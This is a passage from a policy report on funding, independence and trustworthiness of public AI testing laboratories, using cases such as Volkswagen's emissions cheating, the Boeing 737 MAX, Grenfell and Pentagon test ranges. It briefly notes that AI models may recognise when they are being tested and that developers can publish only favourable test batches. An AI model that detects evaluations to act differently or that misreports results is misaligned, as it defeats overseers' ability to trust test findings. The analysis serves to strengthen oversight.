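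No single price per test would raise the $67 million needed to keep the center open. The most the center could raise above its direct costs is $42 million, by charging $1.55 million for each of 29 tests. It would still be worth keeping open. If it charged only the direct cost of $100,000 per test, developers would order 58 tests, worth $84 million more to them than they paid. That exceeds the $67 million even without counting the benefit to the public.

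This is an old problem in economics. Stein and Wolf (1977), in *Pricing Policies for the Space Shuttle*, compared four pricing policies for RAND, a US research organization. Only two led to efficient use of the shuttle, and average-cost pricing, the formula above, was not one of them. One of the two charged each user the extra cost of its own flight, which corresponds to d here. The other charged in several parts, for example a fixed subscription plus a small fee for each use. Stein and Wolf found it harder to say who should pay the fixed cost, because that is partly a question of fairness.

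### Weapons programs that paid for overhead

The US military tests weapons at a group of large sites called the Major Range and Test Facility Base. Since 1974, Pentagon policy has been to charge defense users only for direct costs. One version of the Pentagon's rules says the funding system should work without "inhibiting legitimate and valid testing".

The ranges did not always follow the policy. Department of Defense auditors visited five and found that four had included overhead in their rates, wrongly charging defense users $25 million in fiscal years 1987 and 1988. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reported in December 2000 that the military services had cut their institutional funding for the major ranges by about $1 billion since 1990. At the rate the Pentagon was replacing its test equipment and buildings, replacing all of them would have taken 400 years.

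Weapons programs had to pay for testing from the same budgets that paid for the weapons. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Improved Management of Department of Defense Test and Evaluation Facilities* (2002), Senator Mary Landrieu complained that this created "a disincentive for testing". She said that in recent years 66% of Air Force programs had halted operational testing because of major system or safety problems, and that since 1996 about 80% of Army systems had failed to meet their reliability requirements in such tests.

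These figures suggest that many weapons reached their final tests too early, but they do not show how much the charges contributed. Michael Wynne, a senior Pentagon official, agreed at the same hearing that some programs did too little testing during development. He blamed budgets that were too small from the start and pressure to finish quickly, some of it from Congress. He opposed the bill under discussion and predicted that it would not bring the ranges the money they needed.

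In section 232 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2003 (*107th Congress Public Law 314*), Congress told the Pentagon to aim, by fiscal year 2006, to fund its test ranges' overhead fully from central accounts and to charge defense users no more than the direct costs of their own tests. The law defines overhead as the cost of maintaining, operating, upgrading and modernizing the ranges.

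The act also created a Test Resource Management Center to check whether the services had budgeted enough for testing. If its director refuses to certify a budget as adequate, the defense secretary has to tell Congress what the Pentagon will do about it. This makes it harder to cut testing budgets without Congress noticing, though it doesn't guarantee the money.

More than a decade later, Warren, Krull and colleagues (2020) examined how this worked in the Army in *Assessment of Alternative Funding Models for Activities in RDECOM and ATEC*. The Army's major ranges cost $810 million in fiscal year 2016. Half of this came from appropriations for overhead, and 45% came from customers' payments for direct costs. The researchers estimated that charging customers for nearly all the overhead would raise prices by more than 130% and might cause "death spirals" like the one in the illustration.

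The team did not recommend free testing either. Customers who pay nothing ask for too much, so the range has to ration its time, and a range that does not depend on customers has less reason to respond to them. The team also preferred to keep charging overhead at the Army's research centers and at one test center outside the major range system, because these charges pressure managers to drop capabilities that nobody needs anymore. A public AI laboratory could benefit from some of this pressure, since its tests and processors will go out of date much faster than a missile range.

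Commercial customers can leave more easily than an Army program can. The Air Force's Arnold Engineering Development Center in Tennessee tests jet engines and aircraft models. It did practically no purely commercial work because its commercial rates were prohibitive, according to the National Academies' *Cost Effectiveness and Utilization*. Those rates therefore brought in almost nothing to cover the center's overhead.

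### NASA's tunnels under full-cost pricing

NASA made its test facilities recover their full costs from users when some were already losing business. The policy contributed to NASA's decision to close the National Full-Scale Aerodynamics Complex in California, according to *Effect of the Proposed Closure of NASA's Subsonic Wind Tunnels*. The complex contains the two largest wind tunnels in the world.

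In 2004, RAND's *Do NASA's Wind Tunnel and Propulsion Test Facilities Serve National Needs?* assessed 31 major facilities and found that the country needed 29 of them. About two-thirds were well used. The rest were at risk of "financial collapse" because their prices reflected average cost and their use was falling. All three supersonic tunnels were technically competitive, but only one was well used. Low use was a poor sign that the country could do without a tunnel, because an aircraft program might need one intensively for a year and then not again for a decade.

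RAND advised NASA to provide shared support for the test facilities most at risk. Running all the important facilities cost about $130 million a year, less than 1% of NASA's budget, while the country was spending $32–58 billion a year on aerospace research, development and testing. NASA also had a $128 million backlog of maintenance and repairs.

Congress took a similar view in 42 USC 16634, which requires NASA to set charges competitive with those of other test facilities and to give two congressional committees 30 days' notice before seeking full cost recovery. NASA must also budget for a single account large enough to keep its test facilities viable when few people are using them.

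The Air Force agreed to lease the closed complex for $2–4 million a year, SpaceNews reported, and NASA would pay the Air Force whenever NASA needed the tunnels. A NASA official called this a much better deal than paying the whole cost of a facility the agency used only occasionally. RAND's *An Update of the Nation's Long-Term Strategic Needs* (2009) found that a new NASA test program had also improved support for the important facilities. Two of the 29 facilities no longer met a long-term need, so the shared support had to allow for some closures.

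### Rocket companies that paid too little

For decades, private companies launching from the government's rocket ranges, mainly Cape Canaveral in Florida and Vandenberg in California, paid less than their launches cost the government. The Commercial Space Launch Act of 1984 limited the charges to direct costs, such as electricity at the launch pad. It also kept the ranges from accepting equipment or construction work from companies toward upgrades, according to Federal Times' *House lawmakers back Space Force fees for use of launch ranges*.

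Launches increased sharply, and low prices did nothing to discourage them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports that this has strained the ranges. Cape Canaveral used to repair its roads and other infrastructure quarterly, but now has to repair them monthly because of construction traffic at the launch pads. The Space Force, which runs both ranges, pays for the additional work.

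The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2024 finally allowed a charge for overhead. For fiscal years 2024 to 2026, the U.S. Code's *Special authority for provision of space launch support services* capped it at 30% of a company's direct costs and $5 million a year. The Space Force began charging the full 30% in June 2024 and made these estimates:

| Fiscal year | Direct costs recovered | Overhead recovered | Overhead as a share of direct costs |
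|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $58.3 million | $14.5 million | 25% |
| 2026 | $88.7 million | $16.0 million | 18% |

The share falls because a company reaches the $5 million limit once its direct costs pass about $16.7 million. After that, another launch adds nothing to its overhead bill, so the companies that launch most often pay the lowest rate. Overhead charges therefore do not discourage them from launching again, and a subscription would have much the same effect, though the lower rate may look unfair. Without the limit, the Space Force expected to collect about $11 million more in 2026.

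The Space Force had difficulty collecting the money. According to GAO, it didn't know the full direct cost of a commercial launch because its earlier support contracts had not tracked costs by launch. A 2022 audit found that better billing would bring in another $4.2 million a year. Albon (2025) reported in *Space Force shifts upfront range upgrade costs to commercial firms* that the Space Force awarded a $4 billion contract in May 2025 under which companies order many services and pay for them directly.

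The Space Force also has to commit the money within the fiscal year. That is long enough to repair a cable but not to build a bridge, which could take years and cost more than $100 million.

The caps applied only through fiscal 2026, which ended on September 30. The Department of the Air Force's *Increasing Space Launch Capacity Through Space Launch Support Services* (2026) directs commanders to keep collecting overhead after that, as needed to expand capacity. The House Armed Services Committee has proposed extending the caps by five years.

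Rocket companies kept using the launch ranges because a launch earns them money, whereas an AI developer gains much less from a public safety test. An AI testing laboratory that charged for overhead would therefore probably lose customers faster than a launch range, unless the law required the tests.

### Paying for AI tests

An AI testing facility could rely on appropriations, levies on developers, fees for each test, or donated computing power. The choice affects who can withdraw support and how much testing takes place.

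| Source of money | Who can cut it off | Effect on the number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriations | Congress | No price discourages testing, but the budget limits the total |
| Flat levy required by law | Congress, by changing the law | Testing more does not raise a developer's bill |
| Flat levy paid voluntarily | Any developer, by leaving | The same, until developers start to leave |
| Fee for each test | Each developer, unless the test is compulsory | Falls as the price rises |
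| Donated compute or credits | The donor | Rises with the gift and drops when it ends |

The most familiar risk of funding a facility through appropriations is delay. *Congress Passes Short-Term Funding, Putting DOD's $1.5T Budget on Hold* (Hadley, 2026) reports that on September 1, 2026, Congress froze Pentagon spending at existing levels until December 11. A freeze like this hurts a growing agency most. If a freeze held CAISI at $10 million a year for the first ten weeks of a fiscal year, it would have about $2 million to spend, while CAISI+ would need at least $13 million over the same period.

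The Federation of American Scientists memo on CAISI+ recommends a multi-year appropriation with its own budget line. If Congress provided too little, a foundation attached to NIST might raise some of the rest. The memo also suggests that GAO review the center after three years, which would give Congress a chance to cut work that was no longer useful.

Warren and colleagues warn that free tests could attract too many requests. A developer might submit every minor update and leave the public laboratory to do work that the developer's own staff should have done. The laboratory would need the right to refuse requests, and it could reasonably give priority to the models that seem most dangerous.

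**Flat levies.** A flat levy here means one that doesn't depend on how many tests a developer undergoes. Splitting the CAISI+ running costs equally among the five developers that have agreements with CAISI would cost each $13–31 million a year. This is within the $10–50 million per company that Koivula and Tlaie suggested for their common fund. Equal shares would be hard on a smaller company, so Koivula and Tlaie's formula, which charges each company a percentage of its capital spending on AI, is fairer.

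A voluntary levy has the same weakness as full-cost pricing, except that the fixed cost is divided by the number of developers. If one of the five left, the others' minimum share would rise from $13.4 million to $16.8 million, which would give the next one more reason to leave. The National Academies describe a similar danger in test facilities that several agencies fund together, where one partner can put the entire investment at risk by paying less. A compulsory levy would largely remove this danger. Developers could still lobby Congress to lower it, but they would have to do so openly.

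A per-test fee that covers only direct costs does little harm and discourages frivolous requests. A fee that also covers overhead would price out universities and nonprofits, few of which could pay $1.44 million for a test. It would also make the laboratory depend on money from the companies it judges, which has lowered standards in other industries.

If the law required the tests, developers could not skip them, but they could still press for cheaper ones. A developer paying by the token would have a reason to ask for a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task instead of 50 million. The lower limit would reduce the quality of the tests but not their number. The laboratory could prevent this by setting the token limit itself and charging the same fee for every model in a class.

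Donated computing power and credits can make an investigation possible at short notice, as OpenAI's credits did after the Hugging Face attack. But they cover only direct costs, and computing power is the smaller part of the cost of most evaluations. The tester still has to fund salaries from another source. Credits from one developer are also unlikely to work on a rival's models, so a laboratory that relied on them would find it easiest to test the companies that donated the most.

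A bigger problem is that the donor can stop giving after a report it dislikes. Gifts are safer when the donor cannot take them back, such as processors given outright or several years of computing time paid for in advance. The CAISI+ memo mentions partnerships with technology companies as a way to offset some costs, and these terms would suit such partnerships.

Of the four, a compulsory levy or a multi-year appropriation is the best way to pay for overhead. Users could then pay direct costs, and the government could pay for the tests it requests and for those of independent researchers who cannot afford them. The laboratory would have to record the staff time and computing power that each evaluation uses, which the Space Force failed to do for launches. It would also need permission to carry money over between years, because the secure building in the CAISI+ plan would take more than a year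 to complete. A levy that the center had to spend by September 30 could pay for its staff but not for the building.

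## Whether tests run by the manufacturer can be trusted

A government could let developers run the tests and check a sample of the results itself, which would avoid much of the expense of a public facility. US regulators do something similar with car exhaust and new aircraft. Both arrangements are decades old and failed badly in the 2010s, for different reasons.

### How Volkswagen passed the official test

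A carmaker needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it can sell a new model in the United States. To get one, it tests its own cars and sends in the results. It must also disclose any part of the design, including software, that adjusts the emission controls in response to conditions such as speed or temperature. The EPA then selects some cars, partly at random, and tests them again at its laboratory in Ann Arbor, Michigan.

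*EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (EPA Office of Inspector General, 2018) describes the main emissions test. The car drives on rollers that simulate a road, following a set pattern of speeds for 1,874 seconds, or about half an hour. Federal regulations specify the whole pattern, so any laboratory can reproduce it.

Software can easily detect a fixed, public test. According to the EPA's notice of violation, Volkswagen's software tracked steering wheel position, speed, how long the engine had been running and air pressure. A car being tested on rollers speeds up and slows down for half an hour with hardly any steering, which almost never happens on a road. When the readings matched the official test, the software turned the emission controls fully on. In normal driving it turned off key parts of them, and cars with the 2.0-liter diesel engine emitted up to 40 times as much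 pollution as the standards allowed.

A small road study led to the discovery of Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. In 2014 engineers at West Virginia University, working for the nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation, fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars, two of them Volkswagens, and drove them on ordinary roads. The Volkswagens emitted far more than the legal limit. A fault could have produced the same readings, so they did not prove fraud, and for about a year Volkswagen blamed technical problems. It admitted using software to cheat on the tests only after the EPA and California's regulator made clear that they would not certify its 2016 diesels without a proper explanation.

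The EPA publicly accused Volkswagen in September 2015. By January 2017 the case had cost the company $4.3 billion in civil and criminal penalties, and prosecutors had indicted six executives and employees.

### What ownership of the laboratory explains

Volkswagen's diesels could pass emissions tests in the government's laboratory as well as the company's own, because the EPA ran the same published tests. If the agency had taken over all emissions testing from carmakers and changed nothing else, it would have got the same clean results. Since 2004 manufacturers have also had to test customers' cars at about 10,000 and 50,000 miles, but this did not help because the software could detect an official test at any mileage.

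Ownership explains part of the failure. Only Volkswagen knew what its software did, and it left this out of its applications. The EPA gives that as one reason it missed the fraud. It also says that diesel cars were too small a share of the market to justify extra attention, and that its own repeat tests used only the standard patterns. This is the agency's own account, and the inspector general did not examine how well the EPA's checks had worked before 2015.

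The EPA had reason to expect cheating. In 1974 it had brought a case against Volkswagen itself for failing to disclose two devices that altered the emission controls on about 25,000 cars. Cases against General Motors, Ford and Honda followed in the 1990s. Over the years, the agency responded by tightening its disclosure rules and expanding from one standard test to five. The extra tests covered more kinds of driving but were just as public as the first, and disclosure rules do little to stop a company willing to lie.

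After the Volkswagen case, the EPA made its tests harder to predict. It told carmakers that it might test any vehicle, at a place it chose, under any conditions an ordinary driver might meet. This "special testing" includes variations on the standard driving patterns, new patterns, and drives on roads with portable instruments. In January 2017 the agency accused Fiat Chrysler of using an illegal device on Jeep and Ram diesels. Outside experts told the EPA Office of Inspector General that special testing was the most important protection against such devices.

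Manufacturers still run the standard tests and send the results to the EPA. The agency improved the system without taking over their laboratories, but it needed its own laboratory and engineers, and the legal power to refuse a certificate.

The engineers in West Virginia could drive a Volkswagen without Volkswagen knowing, an advantage that AI evaluators often lack. An outside evaluator of an unreleased AI model usually needs a user account from the developer, so the developer can see that a test is under way. The model itself may also recognize that it is being tested.

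### What the FAA delegated to Boeing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies on manufacturers more heavily than the EPA does. It lets some of their employees, called authorized representatives, decide on its behalf whether parts of a new design meet the safety rules. The manufacturer still pays and supervises these employees. The FAA has delegated work for more than 50 years, and regulators in other countries do the same, because a manufacturer's engineers know its products best. In 2018, four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft.

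Two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that automatically pushes the plane's nose down, and the pilots could not regain control. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) presents the findings of an 18-month investigation by the committee's Democratic staff. Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Its harshest judgments are open to debate, but much of its evidence comes from Boeing's documents and other official reviews.

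The FAA delegated more as the project went on. In 2013 Boeing's representatives were responsible for 28 of 87 certification tasks, or about a third. By November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the plane, they had 79 of 91, or 87%. The FAA at first kept the safety documents on MCAS for its own staff to review, but later delegated that review as well. Its office overseeing Boeing had about 45 employees, including 24 engineers, to supervise some 1,500 Boeing representatives.

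Those representatives also had less contact with the FAA than their predecessors. Under the older system, the FAA appointed engineers individually, and they dealt regularly with someone at the agency. Under a program established in 2005, Boeing appointed and managed them, and they communicated with the FAA's specialists through its managers. This saved the FAA time but made it harder for a worried engineer to reach the regulator. One engineer who had worked under both systems told *The Seattle Times* that representatives used to know they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would.

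### What the FAA did not hear

The House Transportation Committee staff found several things that Boeing's representatives knew and did not pass on:

- **A slow response in the simulator.** In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. The investigators found no evidence that any of the four representatives who knew about this told the FAA.
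- **A plan to play down MCAS.** In 2013 Boeing employees proposed describing MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. A representative agreed. Boeing later told the committee that the team had decided to keep using the name MCAS.
- **Doubts about repeated activation.** In 2016 a representative questioned whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated again and again, as it later did in both crashes. Boeing made small adjustments but concluded that the design broke no requirement.
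- **A warning that did not work.** An alert meant to tell pilots that the plane's two sensors disagreed was not working on most of the fleet. Boeing knew this and kept delivering the planes.

The investigators concede that not all of these omissions broke the FAA's rules. Volkswagen ignored a disclosure requirement, whereas Boeing's representatives often had no specific duty to disclose what they knew. Better enforcement would have done little to make Boeing disclose information it could legally withhold.

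In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure" from the company, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Two senior managers on the 737 MAX program later told investigators that they knew of the survey, but they dismissed the idea that undue pressure was a significant problem.

Government employees had similar complaints. In a survey that ended in February 2020, 56% of respondents in the FAA's aircraft certification service believed outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. One employee said meeting with Boeing was like bringing "Nerf weapons" to a knife fight. Only a quarter of the staff in the FAA's wider safety organization answered the survey, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to reply. Still, FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own experts on at least two safety questions. Replacing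 Boeing's representatives with government employees would not have guaranteed that anyone acted on the employees' concerns.

### The safety record and the 2020 reforms

Defenders of delegation point out that US airlines had a strong safety record while it was in use. From 2010 to 2018, the airlines made more than 10 million flights a year, and only one passenger died in an accident. Dan Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, was still citing this record in May 2019, after both 737 MAX crashes.

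That is good evidence that delegation can be safe, but weaker evidence about the kind of delegation Boeing had by 2016, because many of the aircraft flying in those years had their designs approved under the older system. The figures also leave out both 737 MAX crashes, because Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines are not US carriers. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers deserve some of the credit for the safety record. The committee's investigators argue that the record made Boeing and the FAA complacent, which is plausible but hard to prove.

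Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information, including the workings and possible failures of any system that can change a plane's flight path without a pilot's command. The FAA approves new representatives individually. Their employer may not stop them from talking to the agency, and managers who interfere with their work can be fined. The law also extended whistleblower protection to employees of aircraft manufacturers. These changes address what went wrong at Boeing more directly than moving the tests to a government laboratory would have.

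Even after a plane's design is approved, someone has to certify that each finished plane is safe to fly. The FAA stopped letting Boeing do this for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the larger 787 in 2022. In July 2026 it decided to let Boeing certify all planes of both types again, according to Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*. Boeing and the FAA had been doing the final checks in alternate weeks since September 2025, and the agency said that both had similar findings.

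Having a company's inspectors take turns with the government's is an easy way to find out whether the company's are more lenient. But Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing them, and had good reason to be careful while its authority was at stake. The comparison also covered only finished planes, so it doesn't show whether Boeing would tell the FAA about a dangerous flaw in a new design.

### What AI developers let outsiders do

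AI developers face fewer outside checks than carmakers or Boeing, because no US agency has a general right to repeat their tests before a model is released. Outside evaluators are short of time and often cannot verify what the developer tells them about the model, as Charnock and colleagues found.

Developers also influence what the public learns. Brundage and colleagues point out that outsiders usually receive confidential information under individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can have a substantial say in when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the assessor publishes. OpenAI, for example, limited METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

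These limits make it hard to catch a developer that publishes only its best results. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 10% of test runs. A batch of ten runs has about a 35% chance of showing no dangerous behavior. A developer that ran five batches would have about an 88% chance of getting at least one such batch, which it could publish as though it were the only one.

An evaluator who repeated the test with ten new runs would have a 65% chance of seeing the behavior at least once, but would need the same version of the model. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators keep access to a model even after the developer replaces it. Usage limits may also prevent evaluators who can use only the public version from collecting enough runs to draw a firm conclusion.

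### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Evaluators also depend on the developer's employees, who know where to look and can explain what a strange result means. A dispute at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 raised the question of how freely those employees can talk.

On October 1 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. The newspaper later named them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). OpenAI did not say what the information was or who received it.

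ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) covers the three researchers' account, which they gave in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, and OpenAI's public response on October 9. Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave him no further details.

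Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The researchers also feared that OpenAI's internal and external statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

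OpenAI rejected this. It called the researchers' conduct a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It also said it could not do its work without a high degree of trust.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right, and both accounts could be partly true. Talking to METR may have been Korbak's job, and he may still have broken a rule about what to share or how. AI companies need such rules because they hold information that could help attackers or competitors, and OpenAI may be unable to describe what leaked without revealing more. But OpenAI wrote the rules, investigated the alleged breach and decided the punishment. Even if the dismissals were justified, other employees may now be more cautious when answering evaluators' questions.

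### The checks that made self-testing work

Carmakers' own tests became more trustworthy once the EPA started repeating them in ways the companies could not predict. Selecting cars at random was not enough while carmakers knew what the test would be. AI evaluators could also vary their tasks and, once a model is on sale, test it from ordinary accounts that the developer cannot identify. Comparing the results with the developer's published scores would show whether it had overstated the model's safety. Testing from ordinary accounts would not work for unreleased models or agents that the developer uses only internally.

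Evidence from ordinary use can also reveal what a laboratory misses, but it may come too late. Volkswagen's cars polluted for years, and regulators still had time to argue with the company and fix the problem. After the first 737 MAX crash, the planes kept flying for more than four months, until a second crash killed another 157 people. Records of real use are therefore good for finding an AI model's frequent, minor failures, but they are a poor way to discover that it can help someone start a pandemic.

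Penalties work only if companies expect to get caught. Outside experts told the EPA's inspector general that they had assumed the threat of severe US penalties and a ruined reputation would deter fraud. But if a company thinks it has a 1% chance of getting caught, even a $4.3 billion penalty has an expected cost of only $43 million.

Boeing faced far smaller fines. In 2015 it settled a series of FAA enforcement cases for $12 million, with up to $24 million more if it broke the agreement. The full $36 million would have been less than 0.05% of its gross profits over the five years when most of the violations occurred.

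Restricting sales can be more effective. Volkswagen confessed when it risked being unable to sell diesels in 2016. After a panel flew off a 737 MAX in midair in January 2024, the FAA limited Boeing to building 38 of the planes a month, and gradually raised the limit to 47 by the summer of 2026. CAISI has no comparable power over AI developers.

Employees can notice a problem before any of these checks reveal it. Boeing employees raised doubts about MCAS years before the first crash, when there were no field data or outside tests to reveal the danger. AI companies could make it safer to speak up by agreeing in writing which questions their employees may answer for an evaluator, and by letting someone outside the company decide disputes over confidential information. Both measures would cost far less than building a laboratory.

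## How public and shared testers lose their independence

Outside checks on a manufacturer work only if the testers are willing to report bad results. A tester can lose that willingness, even without taking a bribe, if it needs something from the people its findings would upset. Lawyers and economists call it capture when a tester or regulator comes to serve those it depends on instead of the public.

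A public or shared AI laboratory could be captured by its customers if it needs their fees. It could also depend on the AI industry for expert staff and for the models it tests, or be controlled by the government of the day, which sets its budget and appoints its director. Testing bodies have experienced all three kinds of dependence, but the evidence that it changed their findings is much stronger in some cases than in others.

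### A fire laboratory that needed its customers

Britain's Building Research Establishment (BRE) began in 1921 as a government research station and became the country's leading authority on how buildings burn. In 1997 the government privatized it under the ownership of a nonprofit foundation, so no manufacturer ever controlled the laboratory. But BRE now had to earn its own income, partly by charging manufacturers to test their products.

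In June 2017 a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a 24-story apartment block in London, and killed 72 people. The tower's new cladding panels had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely, and the insulation behind them was also combustible. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report*, published in September 2024, found that manufacturers had systematically misled the market, and that poor testing practices and record-keeping at the Building Research Establishment (BRE) had left it open to manipulation.

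One of those manufacturers, Celotex, made most of the tower's insulation. In early 2014 a wall containing the insulation failed a fire test at BRE. In this test, staff light a fire at the base of a mock-up several stories high and measure how far the fire spreads. Celotex tried again that May with fire-resistant boards added at critical points, and the wall passed. The inquiry found that BRE was complicit in this. BRE's test report did not mention the boards, and Celotex used the result to sell the insulation for tall buildings.

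The inquiry also saw signs that BRE had sometimes put keeping its existing customers happy ahead of rigor and public safety. Britain's national accreditation body, which was supposed to check that laboratories like BRE were competent, relied too heavily on them to be candid. Under plans to license private AI evaluators, the licensing agency could make the same mistake.

But fees explain only part of what went wrong. The inquiry traced BRE's poor work on external walls back to 1991, six years before privatization. The government's conduct as a customer was also a problem. In 2001 BRE tested panels with the same type of polyethylene core for the government, and they burned violently. Officials neither published the result nor tightened the rules, and keeping the laboratory in public ownership would not have made them publish it. After privatization they also limited the advice they sought from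 BRE and sometimes cut its investigations short.

The inquiry recommended a single construction regulator that would also test and certify products. In February 2025 the government agreed to create the regulator but refused to give it testing and certification, saying this would create a new conflict of interest. The concern is reasonable, because a regulator that had certified a dangerous product would have to admit its own mistake before acting against the manufacturer. The government consulted on the regulator's design in December 2025. Under its plans, other laboratories would keep testing products for manufacturers, with closer supervision.

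The inquiry also recommended that manufacturers give the regulator a product's full testing history, including failed tests. The same rule would be useful for AI, whoever owns the laboratory. A developer would have to hand over every evaluation of a model, so it could not repeat a test until the model passed and then submit only the last result.

### Staff and models from the industry

A tester that charges no fees still needs people who understand frontier models, and many such people have worked for the companies that build the models. Transformer reports that CAISI's head of AI safety in 2026 was Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment work at OpenAI. Collin Burns, the director whom the White House removed after four days, came from Anthropic. Officials also go on to work for the companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of CAISI's predecessor, joined Anthropic in 2025. Rishi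 Sunak, who set up AISI as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft the same year.

None of these moves shows that anyone softened a finding, and research on other agencies is mixed. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) found signs that lawyers at the US securities regulator worked harder on their cases when they might later take private jobs, possibly because a tough record can show future employers that a lawyer is good.

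AI testers who may later work for developers have reasons to be both thorough and lenient. Finding a flaw that everyone else missed would impress almost any developer, while publishing a harsh report about a particular company might make it reluctant to hire the author. A long ban on joining developers would reduce the incentive to be lenient, but it would also make government jobs, which already pay less, even harder to fill. Recruitment would suffer less if testing facilities kept new staff off evaluations of their former employers for a year or two and had people with no pending job offer approve the final reports.

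Industry experience can also be a political liability. Transformer attributes Burns's removal partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) originally reported that Burns would leave CAISI altogether, but later withdrew that claim. If a job at one developer makes an expert unacceptable to the government of the day, very few candidates for director remain.

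Testers depend more immediately on developers for access to models. AISI has no legal right to test a model, so developers can refuse. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that AISI would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

AISI also does research with the companies it tests. Its partnership with Google DeepMind includes shared data and joint publications, and it works with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere under wider agreements between those companies and the British government. These arrangements give its researchers material they could not get otherwise, so the institute has more to lose if it offends a developer.

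So far there is little sign that this has kept AISI from finding faults. According to Transformer, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found, and none that CAISI found. The developers wrote these documents, though, and may have left some findings out. A legal right to test, like the one the European Commission has, would let AISI publish an unwelcome result without risking its access to the next model.

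### Cuts at the Pentagon's test office

Public money and a legal mandate do not protect a tester from its own government. Congress created the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it did not trust the military services to judge their own weapons. The services still run most of the tests, but the office approves the plans for major programs and tells the defense secretary and Congress whether the weapons work. The Senate confirms the office's director, who can report to the secretary without anyone else's permission.

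In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 46: 30 civilians, 15 members of the military and one senior executive. He also ended its contractor support. He wrote that an internal review had found redundant and nonessential work that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year.

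Some duplication was likely, since each service has its own test organization. But Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, warned that the office might no longer be able to oversee critical programs. CNN reported in June 2025 that the order had followed the office's decision to oversee the testing of Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile defense system. The timing does not prove that the decision prompted the order, but a defense secretary who wanted less scrutiny of a favored program could have issued the same one. The law required the office to exist and to report every year, but it did not set its staffing level.

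### What CAISI can still publish

On June 9, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the administration had restricted CAISI. Officials told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented Executive Order 14409, according to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

The pause did not cover everything, although ABC News wrote in November that the center had stopped publishing its research. On July 17, NIST (2026) released CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. The same month, CAISI and AISI jointly assessed another Chinese model's hacking ability in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The center's NIST news page also has an item on GLM-5.3, which came out in August, and draft guidance, open for public comment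 until February 2027, on measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task.

CAISI has therefore kept publishing about Chinese models, but the page lists no new report devoted to an American one. Such reports were already rare. The only one on the page is a joint test with AISI from before CAISI took its present role in 2025. The pause may have stopped few imminent reports, but it came just as new agreements were giving CAISI more unreleased American models to test.

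Security is a legitimate reason for some secrecy. Merve Hickok, who leads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, strongly opposes the administration's approach. But in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026), she accepts that classifying the government's hacking benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks it can and cannot detect. Foreign spies could also learn from a detailed report which company's weights are most worth stealing.

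Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, took a middle position in a June 26 letter to two White House officials (Budd, 2026). He agreed that adversaries might steal technology or tamper with models, and that the NSA's expertise was essential. But he asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He pointed out that its reports on security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products.

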